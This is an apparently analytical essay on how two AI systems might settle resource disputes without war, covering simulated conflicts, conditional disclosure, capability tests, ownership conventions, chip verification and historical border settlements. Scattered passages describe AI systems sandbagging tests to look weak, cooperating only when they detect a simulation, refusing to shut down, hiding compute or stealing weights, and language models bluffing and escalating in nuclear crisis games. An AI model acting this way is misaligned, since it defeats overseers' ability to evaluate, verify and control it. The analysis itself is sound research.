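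Both conditions are hard to check because they concern what B would have done in circumstances that never arose. The existing proof that each agent would choose to join assumes that agents can verify precisely what a counterpart would have done. It also assumes that A does not expect B to stay out and bargain harder because A joined.

Agents that can't agree on a complete simulation might still remove the worst part of a war. In one of the Center's examples, A demands half the say over a successor's values. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. They could keep their demands but agree that, if the talks fail, each will attempt a takeover without the device.

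### Agreeing on a simulator

A and B may insist on different simulators. If the simulator replaces the talks, A will want the one that counts costs, which gives A 50, and B will want the one that gives B 60. This is an example of what the Center calls the selection problem, in which agents may fight over which of several arrangements to use even though each would benefit them all.

The parties could have the same dispute over the simulation's inputs, because someone has to decide whether the simulated war allows surprise attacks, how long it lasts and whether allies join in.

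### Revealing strength without giving it away

Simulating a conflict also requires knowing what each side can do, and some advantages last only while they stay secret. In an online discussion of how superintelligences might avoid war, one participant imagined an AI that demands a larger share because of a hidden advantage. Its rival asks for proof, but the AI objects that proof would waste the advantage. The participant suggested that the two agree on a way to check the claim, with the rival committed in advance to concede more if the check confirms it. Another participant objected that learning of an advantage helps the rival counter it, and that the advantage might itself be a way to cheat on such commitments.

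*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyses a case in which an inspection reveals too much. A country's army may be weak or strong, and the country has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who measure the army's strength also learn where the weak point is.

Suppose, in a similar case, that A thinks B has a 40% chance of winning a war and offers it 40 of the 100 units. B's true chance is 60%, and each side would lose 15 units in a war. If A inspected B, it would raise its offer to 60. But it would also learn which of two data centres B depends on, and could then do B 25 units of damage in a surprise attack. Without the inspection, A would not risk an attack, because it would have to guess which data centre to hit.

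B then expects 60 − 25 = 35 from allowing the inspection, 40 from accepting A's first offer and 45 from war, so it fights even though it could have proved its strength.

Normally, the ability to prove strength is enough to prevent this. The strongest agents reveal their strength, the next strongest do the same to avoid being mistaken for weaker ones, and so on until silence is a sign of weakness. This process fails here because of B's weak point.

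DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which B reveals its information only if A's program is sure to disclose in return and keep to an agreed course of action. Here, that agreement would rule out the surprise attack. They prove that agents with such programs can reach any efficient outcome as an equilibrium, provided each agent gets at least what it could expect if the others tried to punish it.

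If two programs each check whether the other will disclose before disclosing themselves, they could keep checking forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore give each program a small chance of disclosing and cooperating without fully checking the other, which eventually stops the process. A program that cheats can exploit this only slightly. If the chance is 1% at each step and the largest possible payoff is 100 units, cheating gains at most about 2 units.

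Showing a rival the program could expose the private information inside it. To prevent this, the agents might put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code in full. The copies report only what the agents have agreed to disclose, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out more. Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique for computing a joint result from secret inputs, might help build something similar. Such a box could presumably also run the war simulation and output only the winner, which would reveal very little to the loser about the winner's plans.

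Cryptography can prove that a computation ran correctly on the inputs it received, but not that those inputs were true. B could describe weapons it doesn't have, so A would still need some way to inspect the physical world. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and commitment abilities their solution requires.

### Making the loser comply

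Powell compares the costless lottery to arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute may prefer arbitration to an expensive lawsuit if their chances are about the same in both. But arbitration is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling or go to court anyway.

A single winner-takes-all draw has this weakness, because the loser gets nothing and so has a reason to fight. In the earlier case, where war lowers each side's payoff by 15, A can expect 25 from a real war and B can expect 45.

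Dividing the units 40–60 avoids the problem, because both sides get more than they expect from war. This works only if the division doesn't change who would win a war. A could also keep 25 units and B 45, and they could draw lots for the remaining 30 at even odds. That gives them 40 and 60 on average, and the loser of the draw has nothing to gain by fighting.

If the prize is indivisible, the sides could place it beyond either's control before the draw. One participant in the online discussion proposed that the two AIs build a joint successor at a site they both monitor and gradually transfer all their resources to it. The successor could then carry out the result of the draw, whichever side lost. Finally, the two original AIs would shut down together, though another participant pointed out that one of them might cheat by not shutting down.

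### What capability tests can measure

Testing already has trouble keeping up with AI systems. In November 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time.

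Scores become very imprecise when a model can do nearly everything on a test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate for its predecessor was about five hours, so the test barely distinguished the two models.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The open-ended ones are harder to score because their answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Planning a war probably involves a lot of judgment of this kind, so a model's coding score might be a poor guide to how well it would plan one.

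Equal ratios between scores don't mean equal differences in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Comparisons between systems may be more reliable than their individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the estimated rate of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Simulating a conflict mostly requires knowing how A compares with B, and an error that inflates both scores equally has little effect on that comparison.

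A system can also fail a test on purpose. Passing a well-guarded test is therefore good evidence of an ability, but failing is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing. An AI negotiating for a larger share has reason to do its best on the test, whereas one planning a surprise attack has reason to look weak. Developers could also exaggerate a model's abilities, perhaps by giving it more computing power for the test than it would have in a conflict.

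Secrecy already limits what outside evaluators can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is close to the arrangement suggested earlier, in which a rival sees only an outside evaluator's verdict. Even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who saw the unredacted evidence remained quite uncertain about how to interpret much of it.

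### Language models in simulated crises

A conflict simulator would also have to predict what each side would choose to do. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three language models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, including one game for each model against itself. On each turn, both models announced an intended action and then privately chose their real one. How often each model beat the others depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline.

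| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with a deadline. Six games is a small sample, and the scenarios differed in other ways, so the deadlines may not explain the whole reversal. The reversal would be a problem for A and B whatever its cause, because their choice of scenario could decide which of them was more likely to win.

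The models also bluffed. Their actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time overall. Claude's matched 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once a crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. A rival that judged Claude by its record in small disputes would have underestimated how far it would go in large ones. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

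A model can also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on thousands of multiple-choice prompts about nuclear policy, running each prompt five times per model. On the prompts about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and 24% of the time they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%), although some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

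*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) compares runs that differed only in language. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate. When the two sides held equal resources, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. Not all models are this sensitive to language, since five of the nine launched in most runs in every language.

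Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies and may behave differently. Random variation between runs would not be a serious problem for a simulator, because A and B could average over many runs. But averaging can't remove the effect of a deadline or a language, so they would have to negotiate over those too.

If the simulator used copies of A and B as the commanders, the copies might behave differently from the originals. DiGiovanni and Clifton worry that a program that detects it is in a simulation could cooperate there and cheat in reality, so their design hides the simulation from it. A copy fighting a simulated war might instead take risks that the original would avoid, because its losses would not be real.

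## Current holdings as the fallback

A simulated war needs a forecast of how two systems would fight. A fallback based on current holdings needs only a count of what each side controls. Turning the count into a fallback takes four steps:

1. List the resources that matter, such as chips, money and trained models.
2. Choose the date on which to count them.
3. Value them in a common unit.
4. Assume that each side would keep its own resources if the talks failed.

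In our example, today's holdings of 50 and 20 lead to a split of 65–35.

The date and the final assumption are both problematic. A has already taken 10 units from B, so B has good reason to doubt that it could keep the other 20.

### What protects the holdings

Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that the two sides' fallback payoffs are fixed only if something protects them from what happens in the talks. When a business negotiation fails normally, both people go home. But if one of them makes a serious threat, the other may call the police, so the first person's payoff from failure depends on how they behaved during the talks. Going home works as a fallback because people are protected there by walls and by norms such as minding your own business.

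Critch calls a protective layer of this kind a boundary. Examples include skin, a fence, a firewall and a national border. To find the fallback, Critch suggests looking for the protections that exist before the talks begin, in this order:

- Is there a strong physical barrier around each side's resources?
- If not, is there a social convention against crossing the line between them?
- If not, would the two sides have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which side each would be on?

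B's barriers have failed at least once, and no convention stopped A. On the third question, two systems that didn't know which of them would be stronger would probably have agreed not to take from each other, because seizures create nothing and guarding against them uses up resources. But that agreement would have protected the 40 and 30 units they had before the seizure, so it supports using those holdings as the fallback rather than today's.

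Critch offers all this as a research idea. The third test also has a practical weakness, because an agreement that A would have made protects B only if A acts as if the agreement exists.

In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov suggests there may be a series of fallbacks. If talks fail and one side crosses a boundary, the conflict escalates by a step, and the two sides can bargain again from tighter boundaries. For A and B, 50 and 20 might be only the first fallback, and the next might be whatever each could defend in a limited fight.

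### Possession as a convention

Current holdings have one clear advantage over the odds of winning a war as a fallback, because both sides can see many of the holdings. Possession is also an obvious way to settle who gets what, and it can work even if owners are no stronger than anyone else.

Biologists study this with an extra strategy in the hawk–dove game, called "bourgeois". A bourgeois animal fights like a hawk when it owns the territory in dispute and retreats like a dove when it is the intruder. Suppose again that the prize is worth 40 and a serious injury costs 100, and that each animal is the owner half the time. Formulas from the University of Maryland then give these average payoffs to the animal in each row:

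| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −30 | 40 | 5 |
| Dove | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Bourgeois | −15 | 30 | 20 |

A hawk that meets a bourgeois animal gets 40 when the bourgeois animal is the intruder and averages −30 when it is the owner, for an overall average of 5. Two bourgeois animals never fight each other, and each averages 20. Neither hawks nor doves can spread in a bourgeois population, and its members do better than the average of 12 in the stable mixture of hawks and doves.

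This holds only if the loss from an injury is greater than the value of the prize. If that loss were 30, a hawk among bourgeois animals would average 22.5, and the animals would stop deferring to owners.

In the model, the opposite rule, under which owners always give way to intruders, is also stable under the same conditions. But Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, knew of only two species in which anyone had reported it, a social spider and a captive fish.

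Their explanation is that fighting changes the population. In their model, animals without a territory visit occupied ones and decide whether to challenge the owner. When more of them challenge, more die, which shortens the wait for a vacant territory and makes holding back more attractive. Owners have no similar reason to give way, because a territory is worth more when fewer challengers are around.

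Kokko and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of death rates and other conditions, starting each time with a population in which everyone fought. Full or partial respect for owners evolved in 592 cases, and everyone went on fighting in 398. Intruders came to win unopposed in the other 10, where owners died of causes other than fighting at, on average, 44 times the rate of intruders.

People seem to favour owners too. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020) reports that possession led players in a laboratory hawk–dove game to coordinate only on the rule that the owner wins, and that they coordinated best when the owner had earned the asset. A's claim to the 10 units it took from B might therefore carry less weight than its claim to the other 40, at least with negotiators who think as people do.

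### Do owners win because they are owners?

An early field experiment seemed to confirm the theory. Male speckled wood butterflies wait for females in patches of sunlight. A researcher netted the owner of a patch, let another male move in, and then released the first. The new owner won every time. But Leimar and McNamara report that in later observations, an owner that left for a while usually won its patch back from the newcomer after a contest in the air. They think owners generally win because they are stronger or have more reason to persist.

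In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) disagreed. Owners sometimes value a territory more than intruders do, but he thought this usually made no difference because ownership would settle the contest anyway.

The evidence is hard to interpret because intruders that respect ownership often retreat without a fight. Kokko and colleagues describe a study of cichlid fish that left out every encounter in which the intruder retreated, which was 95% of them. Researchers can also overestimate respect for ownership, because strong animals tend to become owners and can win most fights even where no animal respects ownership. In one version of Kokko and colleagues' model, 94% of owners were strong fighters, compared with 48% of animals without a territory.

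If possession settles disputes by convention, B might accept a split based on holdings even though it is more likely to win a war. If owners mostly win because they are stronger, holdings are only a rough guide to strength, and B has no reason to accept a split based on them when they understate its strength.

A convention also works only if both sides agree on who the owner is. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* points out that the classical model assumes this agreement. A controls the 10 units it took, but B may still regard itself as their owner. If both then follow the bourgeois rule, they will fight over the units.

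A has two and a half times as much as B, and this inequality may weaken the convention further. In the model in *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016), two equally strong animals can come to respect each other's possessions when their holdings are fairly similar, but not when one has far more than the other.

### How the choice of date rewards grabbing

When A took 10 units from B, A's holdings rose from 40 to 50, B's fell from 30 to 20, and A's share of an agreement rose from 55 to 65.

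When current holdings are the fallback, A gains from any seizure that brings it more than it spent, even if the seizure destroys resources. Suppose half of what A took had been destroyed, leaving A with 45 and B with 20, and pooling still added 30 to their combined holdings. A would get 60 and B 35. A would gain 5, although the two systems together had lost 5.

An announced future date is particularly dangerous because it gives both sides time to act. Suppose each side can take 10 units from the other by spending 3 of its own, and pooling still adds 30. The table shows the agreed shares, with A's first.

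| | B holds back | B takes 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 55, 45 | 45, 52 |
| A takes 10 | 62, 35 | 52, 42 |

Each side does better by taking from the other, whether or not the other does the same. If both take, the seizures cancel out and each side ends up 3 units worse off than if neither had.

Using a past date avoids the rush. If A and B count from the day before the seizure, the split goes back to 55–45. A would still accept, because it now holds only 50. But if A had taken more than 15 units, it would hold more than the 55 it was offered and would do better to reject the deal. An earlier date can therefore undo only fairly small seizures, unless someone can make A give the resources back.

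The parties also have to agree on which date's holdings to use as the fallback, and both know what each date is worth. A will want today's date and B will want the day before the seizure, with 10 units at stake. A system that expects later negotiators to choose a date before any seizure has less reason to seize anything, but it might also hope that they will give up and accept the holdings at the time.

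### When holdings and power diverge

Current holdings can fail as a fallback even when nobody has taken anything, because they may give one side less than it could expect to win by force. In this example, B gets 35 from the agreement but expects 45 from fighting.

*Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) models two sides that take turns proposing how to divide a flow of benefits and keep their existing shares until they agree. Whoever receives an offer can accept it, make a counteroffer or try to take everything by force. Both sides know the odds of winning, but neither knows how much harm fighting would do to the other.

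Powell calls a side dissatisfied if it expects more from force than from the deal the two sides would reach if force were impossible. When both sides are very patient, that deal is the Nash solution with existing shares as the fallback. At most one side can be dissatisfied, because fighting leaves the two with less in total than a deal would, so they can't both expect to gain from it. In our example, B is the dissatisfied side.

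If A knew that fighting would cost B 15 units, A would offer B 45 and there would be no war. Suppose instead that A knows only that the cost is between 5 and 35, with every amount equally likely. B has a 60% chance of winning, so it expects 60 minus its cost from a war. A still expects 25 from a war.

| A's offer to B | Chance that B attacks | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 67% | 38.3 |
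| 45 | 33% | 45 |
| 50 | 17% | 45.8 |
| 55 | 0% | 45 |

If A offers 35, the share based on current holdings, the result is war two times in three. A does best by offering 50, which lowers the risk to one in six. Offering 55 would remove the risk, but in most cases A would then give up more than it needed to.

In Powell's model, a dissatisfied B never answers a low offer by asking for more. If it did, A would work out which versions of B might have made the counteroffer, and would never offer more than it takes to satisfy the one with the lowest cost of fighting. That version would gain nothing by waiting, so it would do better to attack at once. This result depends on the details of the model, since Leventoğlu and Tarar found peaceful equilibria in which a counteroffer settles the dispute.

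War can't happen in Powell's model if the gap between a side's chance of winning and its share of the Nash solution is smaller than the lowest possible cost of fighting. With the costs in the table, B would never attack with less than a 40% chance of winning, because its share is 35 and a fight would cost it at least 5. If neither side minds risk, the chance of war never falls as the gap widens.

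In *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), Powell concludes that war is least likely when each side's current share matches its power, whether power is evenly balanced or lopsided. Political scientists had long argued over whether peace is safer under an even balance or when one side is clearly dominant, and Powell finds that neither view is right in general. However, his model assumes that the balance of power is fixed and that the agreement does not change it, which might not be true if A and B were dividing computing hardware.

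Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In the simplest version of their model, institutions fix each side's peacetime share and nobody can renegotiate it. The cost of war varies at random between nothing and the entire prize, and both sides observe it before deciding whether to fight. The chance of war then equals the gap between a side's chance of winning and its peacetime share. For B, with a 60% chance of winning and a 35% share, the chance of war would be 25%. Herrera and colleagues also report correlations that fit the theory in data on wars between states.

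### What the two sides could verify

The most detailed work on counting AI resources concerns treaties between states, but two AI systems would have to count much the same hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors start with each side's declaration, visit its data centres and count the chips. Cameras or security features in the chips can then show whether any chips leave. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than tracking buildings. Scher and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that large data centres are at least easy to recognise from inside.

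A negotiator whose share depends on its chip holdings has more reason to exaggerate them than to hide them, unlike a state that wants to break a treaty. Inspection is quite good at catching exaggeration, because nobody can show an inspector chips that don't exist. B could still rent chips for the day of the count, which is one reason to keep monitoring afterwards.

Hidden reserves are much harder to rule out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

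Larger hidden sites are easier to find. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is distinctive. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might be able to hide 10,000 chips, and that hiding 100,000 would be difficult but can't be ruled out.

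A party to an AI treaty might hide a data center under the sea. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), an underwater site could support training runs on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. The best chance of detecting one is during construction, by watching the few manufacturers of suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

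A hidden reserve matters even if B doesn't count it among its current holdings. It may make B more likely to win a war, so A will underestimate what B expects from fighting and may offer too little. Revealing the reserve could help A counter it, as with other secret advantages.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for checking what chips are doing as well as where they are. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use attached devices that record network traffic or measurements such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until substantial further research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but their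 value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If AI systems run most of a data centre themselves, there may be very few people to ask.

A bank can confirm how much money B has in an account, but not that B has no accounts elsewhere. Trained models raise a different problem because their weights, the numbers that encode what they have learned, are easy to copy. A could steal B's best model without changing any count of what B holds, even though the model might be worth far less to B once A had it too. Inspecting A's data centres couldn't prove that A had no copy on a drive elsewhere. Checking which models run on monitored chips might reveal a stolen one in use, but A could run it on hidden chips.

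### Equal holdings with different futures

Even a perfect count of current holdings may misstate the fallback if one side's resources are growing faster. Suppose that two systems, C and D, each have computing power that produces 50 units of value this year. C is building new data centres and will produce 100 units next year, while D will stay at 50. Without a deal, C can expect 150 units over the two years and D can expect 100. With a deal, they could produce 300 together.

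If the fallback is based on this year's holdings, the two sides count as equal and each gets 150. D gains 50 from the deal and C gains nothing, so C would refuse if it were growing any faster. If the fallback is instead what each would produce over the two years without a deal, C gets 175 and D gets 125, and both gain 25. But that requires a forecast of C's growth, which C has reason to exaggerate, and an inspector can no longer establish the fallback just by counting what each side holds.

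Growth can also change who would win a fight. Large, rapid shifts in power can cause war (Powell 2006), and a snapshot of current holdings doesn't show whether such shifts are coming.

Valuing the resources is even harder when the stakes are very large. In the comments on Critch's post, John Wentworth said that transferable utility, which the split formula relies on, is a reasonable assumption when the amounts are small enough that each extra unit of money is worth about as much as the last. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the most important negotiations would not meet this condition, such as superintelligences deciding what to do with the resources of the cosmos. Wentworth guessed that the theory could be extended to such cases but had not looked into it.

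## Current holdings in territorial and postwar settlements

A and B would divide their 100 units differently depending on whether they counted today's holdings or those from the day before the seizure. States face the same choice when a war ends, and lawyers and diplomats have old names for the options:

- Under *uti possidetis* (Latin for "as you possess"), each side keeps what it holds when the fighting stops.
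- Under *status quo ante bellum* ("the state of things before the war"), both sides return to the prewar lines.
- Under *uti possidetis juris*, new states keep the administrative borders they inherit at independence, which become international borders.

*Uti possidetis* began as a Roman procedure for disputes over houses and land. The magistrate protected whoever occupied the property, unless that person had taken it from the other by force or stealth, or held it with the other's temporary permission. The winner had a better right to stay for the time being, but had not proved ownership. European states later applied the phrase to land they had taken by force as well. A Roman magistrate would have returned the 10 units A took from B, while a diplomat applying *uti possidetis* would let A keep them.

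### Ghent and Korea

British and American negotiators argued over both rules at Ghent in 1814, near the end of the War of 1812. British troops held part of Maine and several forts, so Britain proposed that each side keep what it had. The Americans insisted on the prewar borders. The British government consulted the Duke of Wellington, who answered that Britain had no right to demand territory given the state of the war, since it didn't control the Great Lakes. Britain gave way, and the two countries agreed to return what they had taken, except for a group of islands that both had claimed before the war. Whoever occupied those islands would stay until commissioners decided who owned them.

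Wellington's point was about the fallback. Britain's position was weaker than the land it occupied suggested, because the war would go on if the talks failed, and he didn't expect Britain to do well enough in it to justify the demand.

The armistice in the Korean War divided the two sides along the front line. When talks opened in July 1951, China and North Korea asked for the 38th parallel, which was roughly the prewar border. The United Nations Command, whose troops were north of the parallel along much of the front, wanted a line based on the armies' positions. In November the two sides agreed to use the front line as it then stood, provided they signed an armistice within 30 days. They missed the deadline and kept fighting until July 1953, largely because they disagreed over the return of prisoners. The final line followed the front at the time of signing, and each army pulled back two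 kilometres to create a demilitarised zone.

### The border between Burkina Faso and Mali

The best-documented use of inherited borders is the court case between Burkina Faso (formerly Upper Volta) and Mali, neighbouring French colonies that became independent in 1960. They settled about 1,000 kilometres of their border by negotiation but fought over part of the rest in 1974. In 1983 they agreed to take the dispute to court. In December 1985, while the case was pending, they fought again for five days, and more than a hundred people died. Both armies then agreed to withdraw from the disputed area. A five-judge chamber of the International Court of Justice (1986) ruled a year later.

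Both states had asked for a decision that respected colonial frontiers, so the judges applied *uti possidetis juris*. They added that the principle holds wherever a colony becomes independent, because it protects new states from wars over their borders.

The judges held that legal title takes priority over actual possession. The two states also agreed that neither could gain any right by administering the other's territory after independence. Moving soldiers or officials into a disputed village in 1974 or 1985 therefore couldn't improve either side's case, whereas a fallback based on current holdings would have rewarded the seizure.

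The principle fixed the border as it stood at independence. The judges wrote that it "stops the clock, but does not put back the hands". The parties disagreed about which date to use. Burkina Faso wanted the days in June and August 1960 when the two countries became independent, and Mali wanted dates in early 1959, when French officials had last exercised their powers over administrative boundaries. They dropped the argument because nobody had moved the border between those dates.

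Colonial officials drew these lines without asking the people who lived there, and the judges acknowledged that the principle seems to conflict outright with the right of peoples to self-determination. They replied that African states had deliberately accepted the old borders, most clearly in a 1964 resolution, because they needed stability to survive and develop. This explains why governments accepted the rule, but it is less of an answer to a community that a colonial line had divided.

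Locating the border was harder than choosing the rule, because no colonial text described the whole boundary. France had abolished Upper Volta in 1932 and restored it in 1947 with its 1932 borders. According to *Case Concerning the Frontier Dispute* (1986), the court's summary of the judgment, the judges treated maps as evidence of where a border ran but not as a source of title. Where other evidence was missing or insufficient, they relied on a French survey map published between 1958 and 1960, partly because a neutral body had drawn it. They also divided two pools, Soum and In Abao, equally between the two states.

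Two episodes from the earlier mediation concern commitment and verification. In 1975 Mali's president told a news agency that his government would comply with the mediators' decision even if they ran the border through Bamako, Mali's capital. Burkina Faso later argued that this statement bound Mali to a line that a legal subcommittee had proposed. The judges disagreed because the two countries could have signed a formal agreement but hadn't. The mediators also wanted an aerial survey of the border, but Mali refused to let the planes fly over its territory, and the mediation went no further.

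Both countries accepted the judgment, and a joint commission then marked out the border, according to Sovereign Limits' *Burkina Faso–Mali*.

### What each rule rewards

If each side keeps what it holds when the fighting stops, both have a reason to attack shortly before then. Two weeks before the Korean armistice, Chinese forces launched a large offensive around Kumsong and pushed the front several kilometres south. They wanted better ground, but they also wanted to punish South Korea's president for releasing prisoners whose fate was still under negotiation. The land they took stayed on their side of the armistice line.

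Fixing the line in advance removes the reward for seizing territory during negotiations, as a 1951 agreement in the Korean War did for 30 days. American critics later complained that the agreement also let the Chinese and North Korean armies dig in and took away the pressure on them to settle. A cut-off date can therefore reduce the fighting but prolong the war.

A return to the prewar line makes conquest less attractive, but only as far as the attacker expects someone to enforce it. Suppose an attack is sure to succeed, the land is worth G, taking it costs C, and r is the chance that the attacker has to give it back. The attack pays if

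(1 − r) × G > C.

An r above 50% is enough to deter the seizure of a province worth 60 that costs 30 to take. For an empty strip of border worth 4 that costs 0.4 to take, r has to be above 90%. Other countries are also less likely to go to any trouble over an empty strip, so they will probably respond most weakly to the seizures that need the firmest response.

Uneven enforcement can encourage attacks more than no enforcement at all. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to win or lose land worth 20, and loses 3 from the fighting either way. If both sides keep what they hold at the end, the attack is worth −3 on average. If outsiders always restore what the attacker loses but let it keep its gains half the time, the attack is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 − 3 = 2 on average. A powerful country with loyal allies might well expect this treatment.

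When a settlement keeps inherited borders, states benefit from having good archives, not from last-minute offensives or occupation. Before independence, the prospect of keeping those borders also gives each future state a reason to lobby whoever draws the administrative map.

### Which borders and ceasefires last

Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, collected data on new international borders created by secession, partition and force in the twentieth century. They found that states had mostly drawn these borders along earlier administrative frontiers rather than ethnic or easily defended lines. Borders that followed administrative frontiers led to fewer later territorial disputes than other new borders, and those disputes were much less likely to become military confrontations. These borders also became stable sooner.

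Carter and Goemans think old frontiers solve two problems. Negotiators could draw a new border in countless places, and using a line already on the map saves them from haggling over each stretch. People on both sides then have to know where the border is and act accordingly, which is easier when tax offices, police forces and roads already stop there. An old frontier can have both advantages even if it is unfair.

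Simply having an agreed border also seems to help. *Signing Up for Peace* finds that, from 1816 to 2001, neighbours who had settled their borders were less likely to have wars or smaller military clashes. The difference remained after controlling for whether both were democracies, since democracies also tend not to fight each other.

Some of this stability may come from the nature of the disputes rather than from where the borders were drawn. Countries that part on good terms can easily adopt an old provincial boundary, whereas a border that follows a front line separates enemies. Neighbours who sign a border treaty may already have been getting on well. The use of old frontiers has also varied a lot. After the First World War, strategic, economic and ethnic considerations shaped many of the new borders in Europe and the Near East.

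Fortna's *Peace Time* examines the agreements states make when a war stops, where the selection problem runs in the opposite direction. Countries tend to work hardest to keep the peace where it is most fragile, so a simple comparison would make strong agreements look useless. After controlling for how decisively the war ended, how destructive it was and the two sides' relative strength, Fortna found that stronger agreements markedly reduced the risk of another war. The measures that helped included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions for handling disputes.

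Carter and Goemans's results suggest that the location of a line matters most, while Fortna's suggest that its protection matters most. These findings are compatible because Carter and Goemans studied new borders and Fortna studied ceasefires, many of which never produce a border. The line in Korea follows no old administrative frontier. It has a demilitarised zone, a joint military commission and an American guarantee for the South, and there has been no second Korean War in more than 70 years. One case can't settle which of these mattered, but it shows that a line can last without following an old frontier.

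### Has conquest become rarer?

Mark Zacher's *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) is the classic account of the norm that countries should not use force to change borders. By Zacher's count, about 80% of territorial wars before 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with about 30% of the 40 such wars between 1946 and 2000.

*The Vanishing Peace*, a dissertation on wars from 1816 to 2007, explains how a norm against annexing conquered land could change bargaining. A victor that can annex land with few consequences has a strong fallback. If annexation brings sanctions and isolation, that fallback is weaker and the defeated side can hold out for more. Peace accords changed accordingly. They used to give the winner new territory, but now they generally restore the earlier border or send the dispute to arbitration.

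The norm also made agreements harder to reach. A defeated country could once sign away a province and hope to retake it later. Retaking it would now break the norm, so the concession is close to permanent and losers are more reluctant to sign. More credible promises usually help negotiators, but here they had the opposite effect. Since the Second World War, fewer than a third of wars between states have ended in a peace treaty. Many have ended in ceasefires that leave the armies in place and the dispute unresolved.

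Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, disputes much of this. Using more complete data on attempted conquests, he finds that attempts to take entire countries became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and then occupied a large area. Today it more often seizes a small area with few people and no garrison, hoping to avoid a war. These seizures have not declined. Altman concludes that states are avoiding actions likely to start a war, and that the decline of conquest is a symptom of the decline of war, not its cause.

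Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Zacher started from territorial wars, which may leave out seizures that nobody resists, while Altman started from attempts to take land. If states have moved from invasions to quiet land grabs, conquest will appear to decline in a list of wars but continue in a list of seizures. That can't explain all of the disagreement, though. *The Vanishing Peace* also finds that neighbours with settled borders became much less likely to fight as the norm strengthened, whereas Altman argues that the new data undermine most of the evidence that the norm suppresses war.

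*Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) examines how nineteenth-century empires also refrained from conquest, which casts doubt on the view that the norm of territorial integrity came from the order built after 1945.

In an earlier article, Altman counted 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a public threat made a state hand over territory. States that wanted land usually took it and left the other side to decide whether to fight, as A did with B's 10 units. Most bargaining theory, including Nash's, concentrates on threats.

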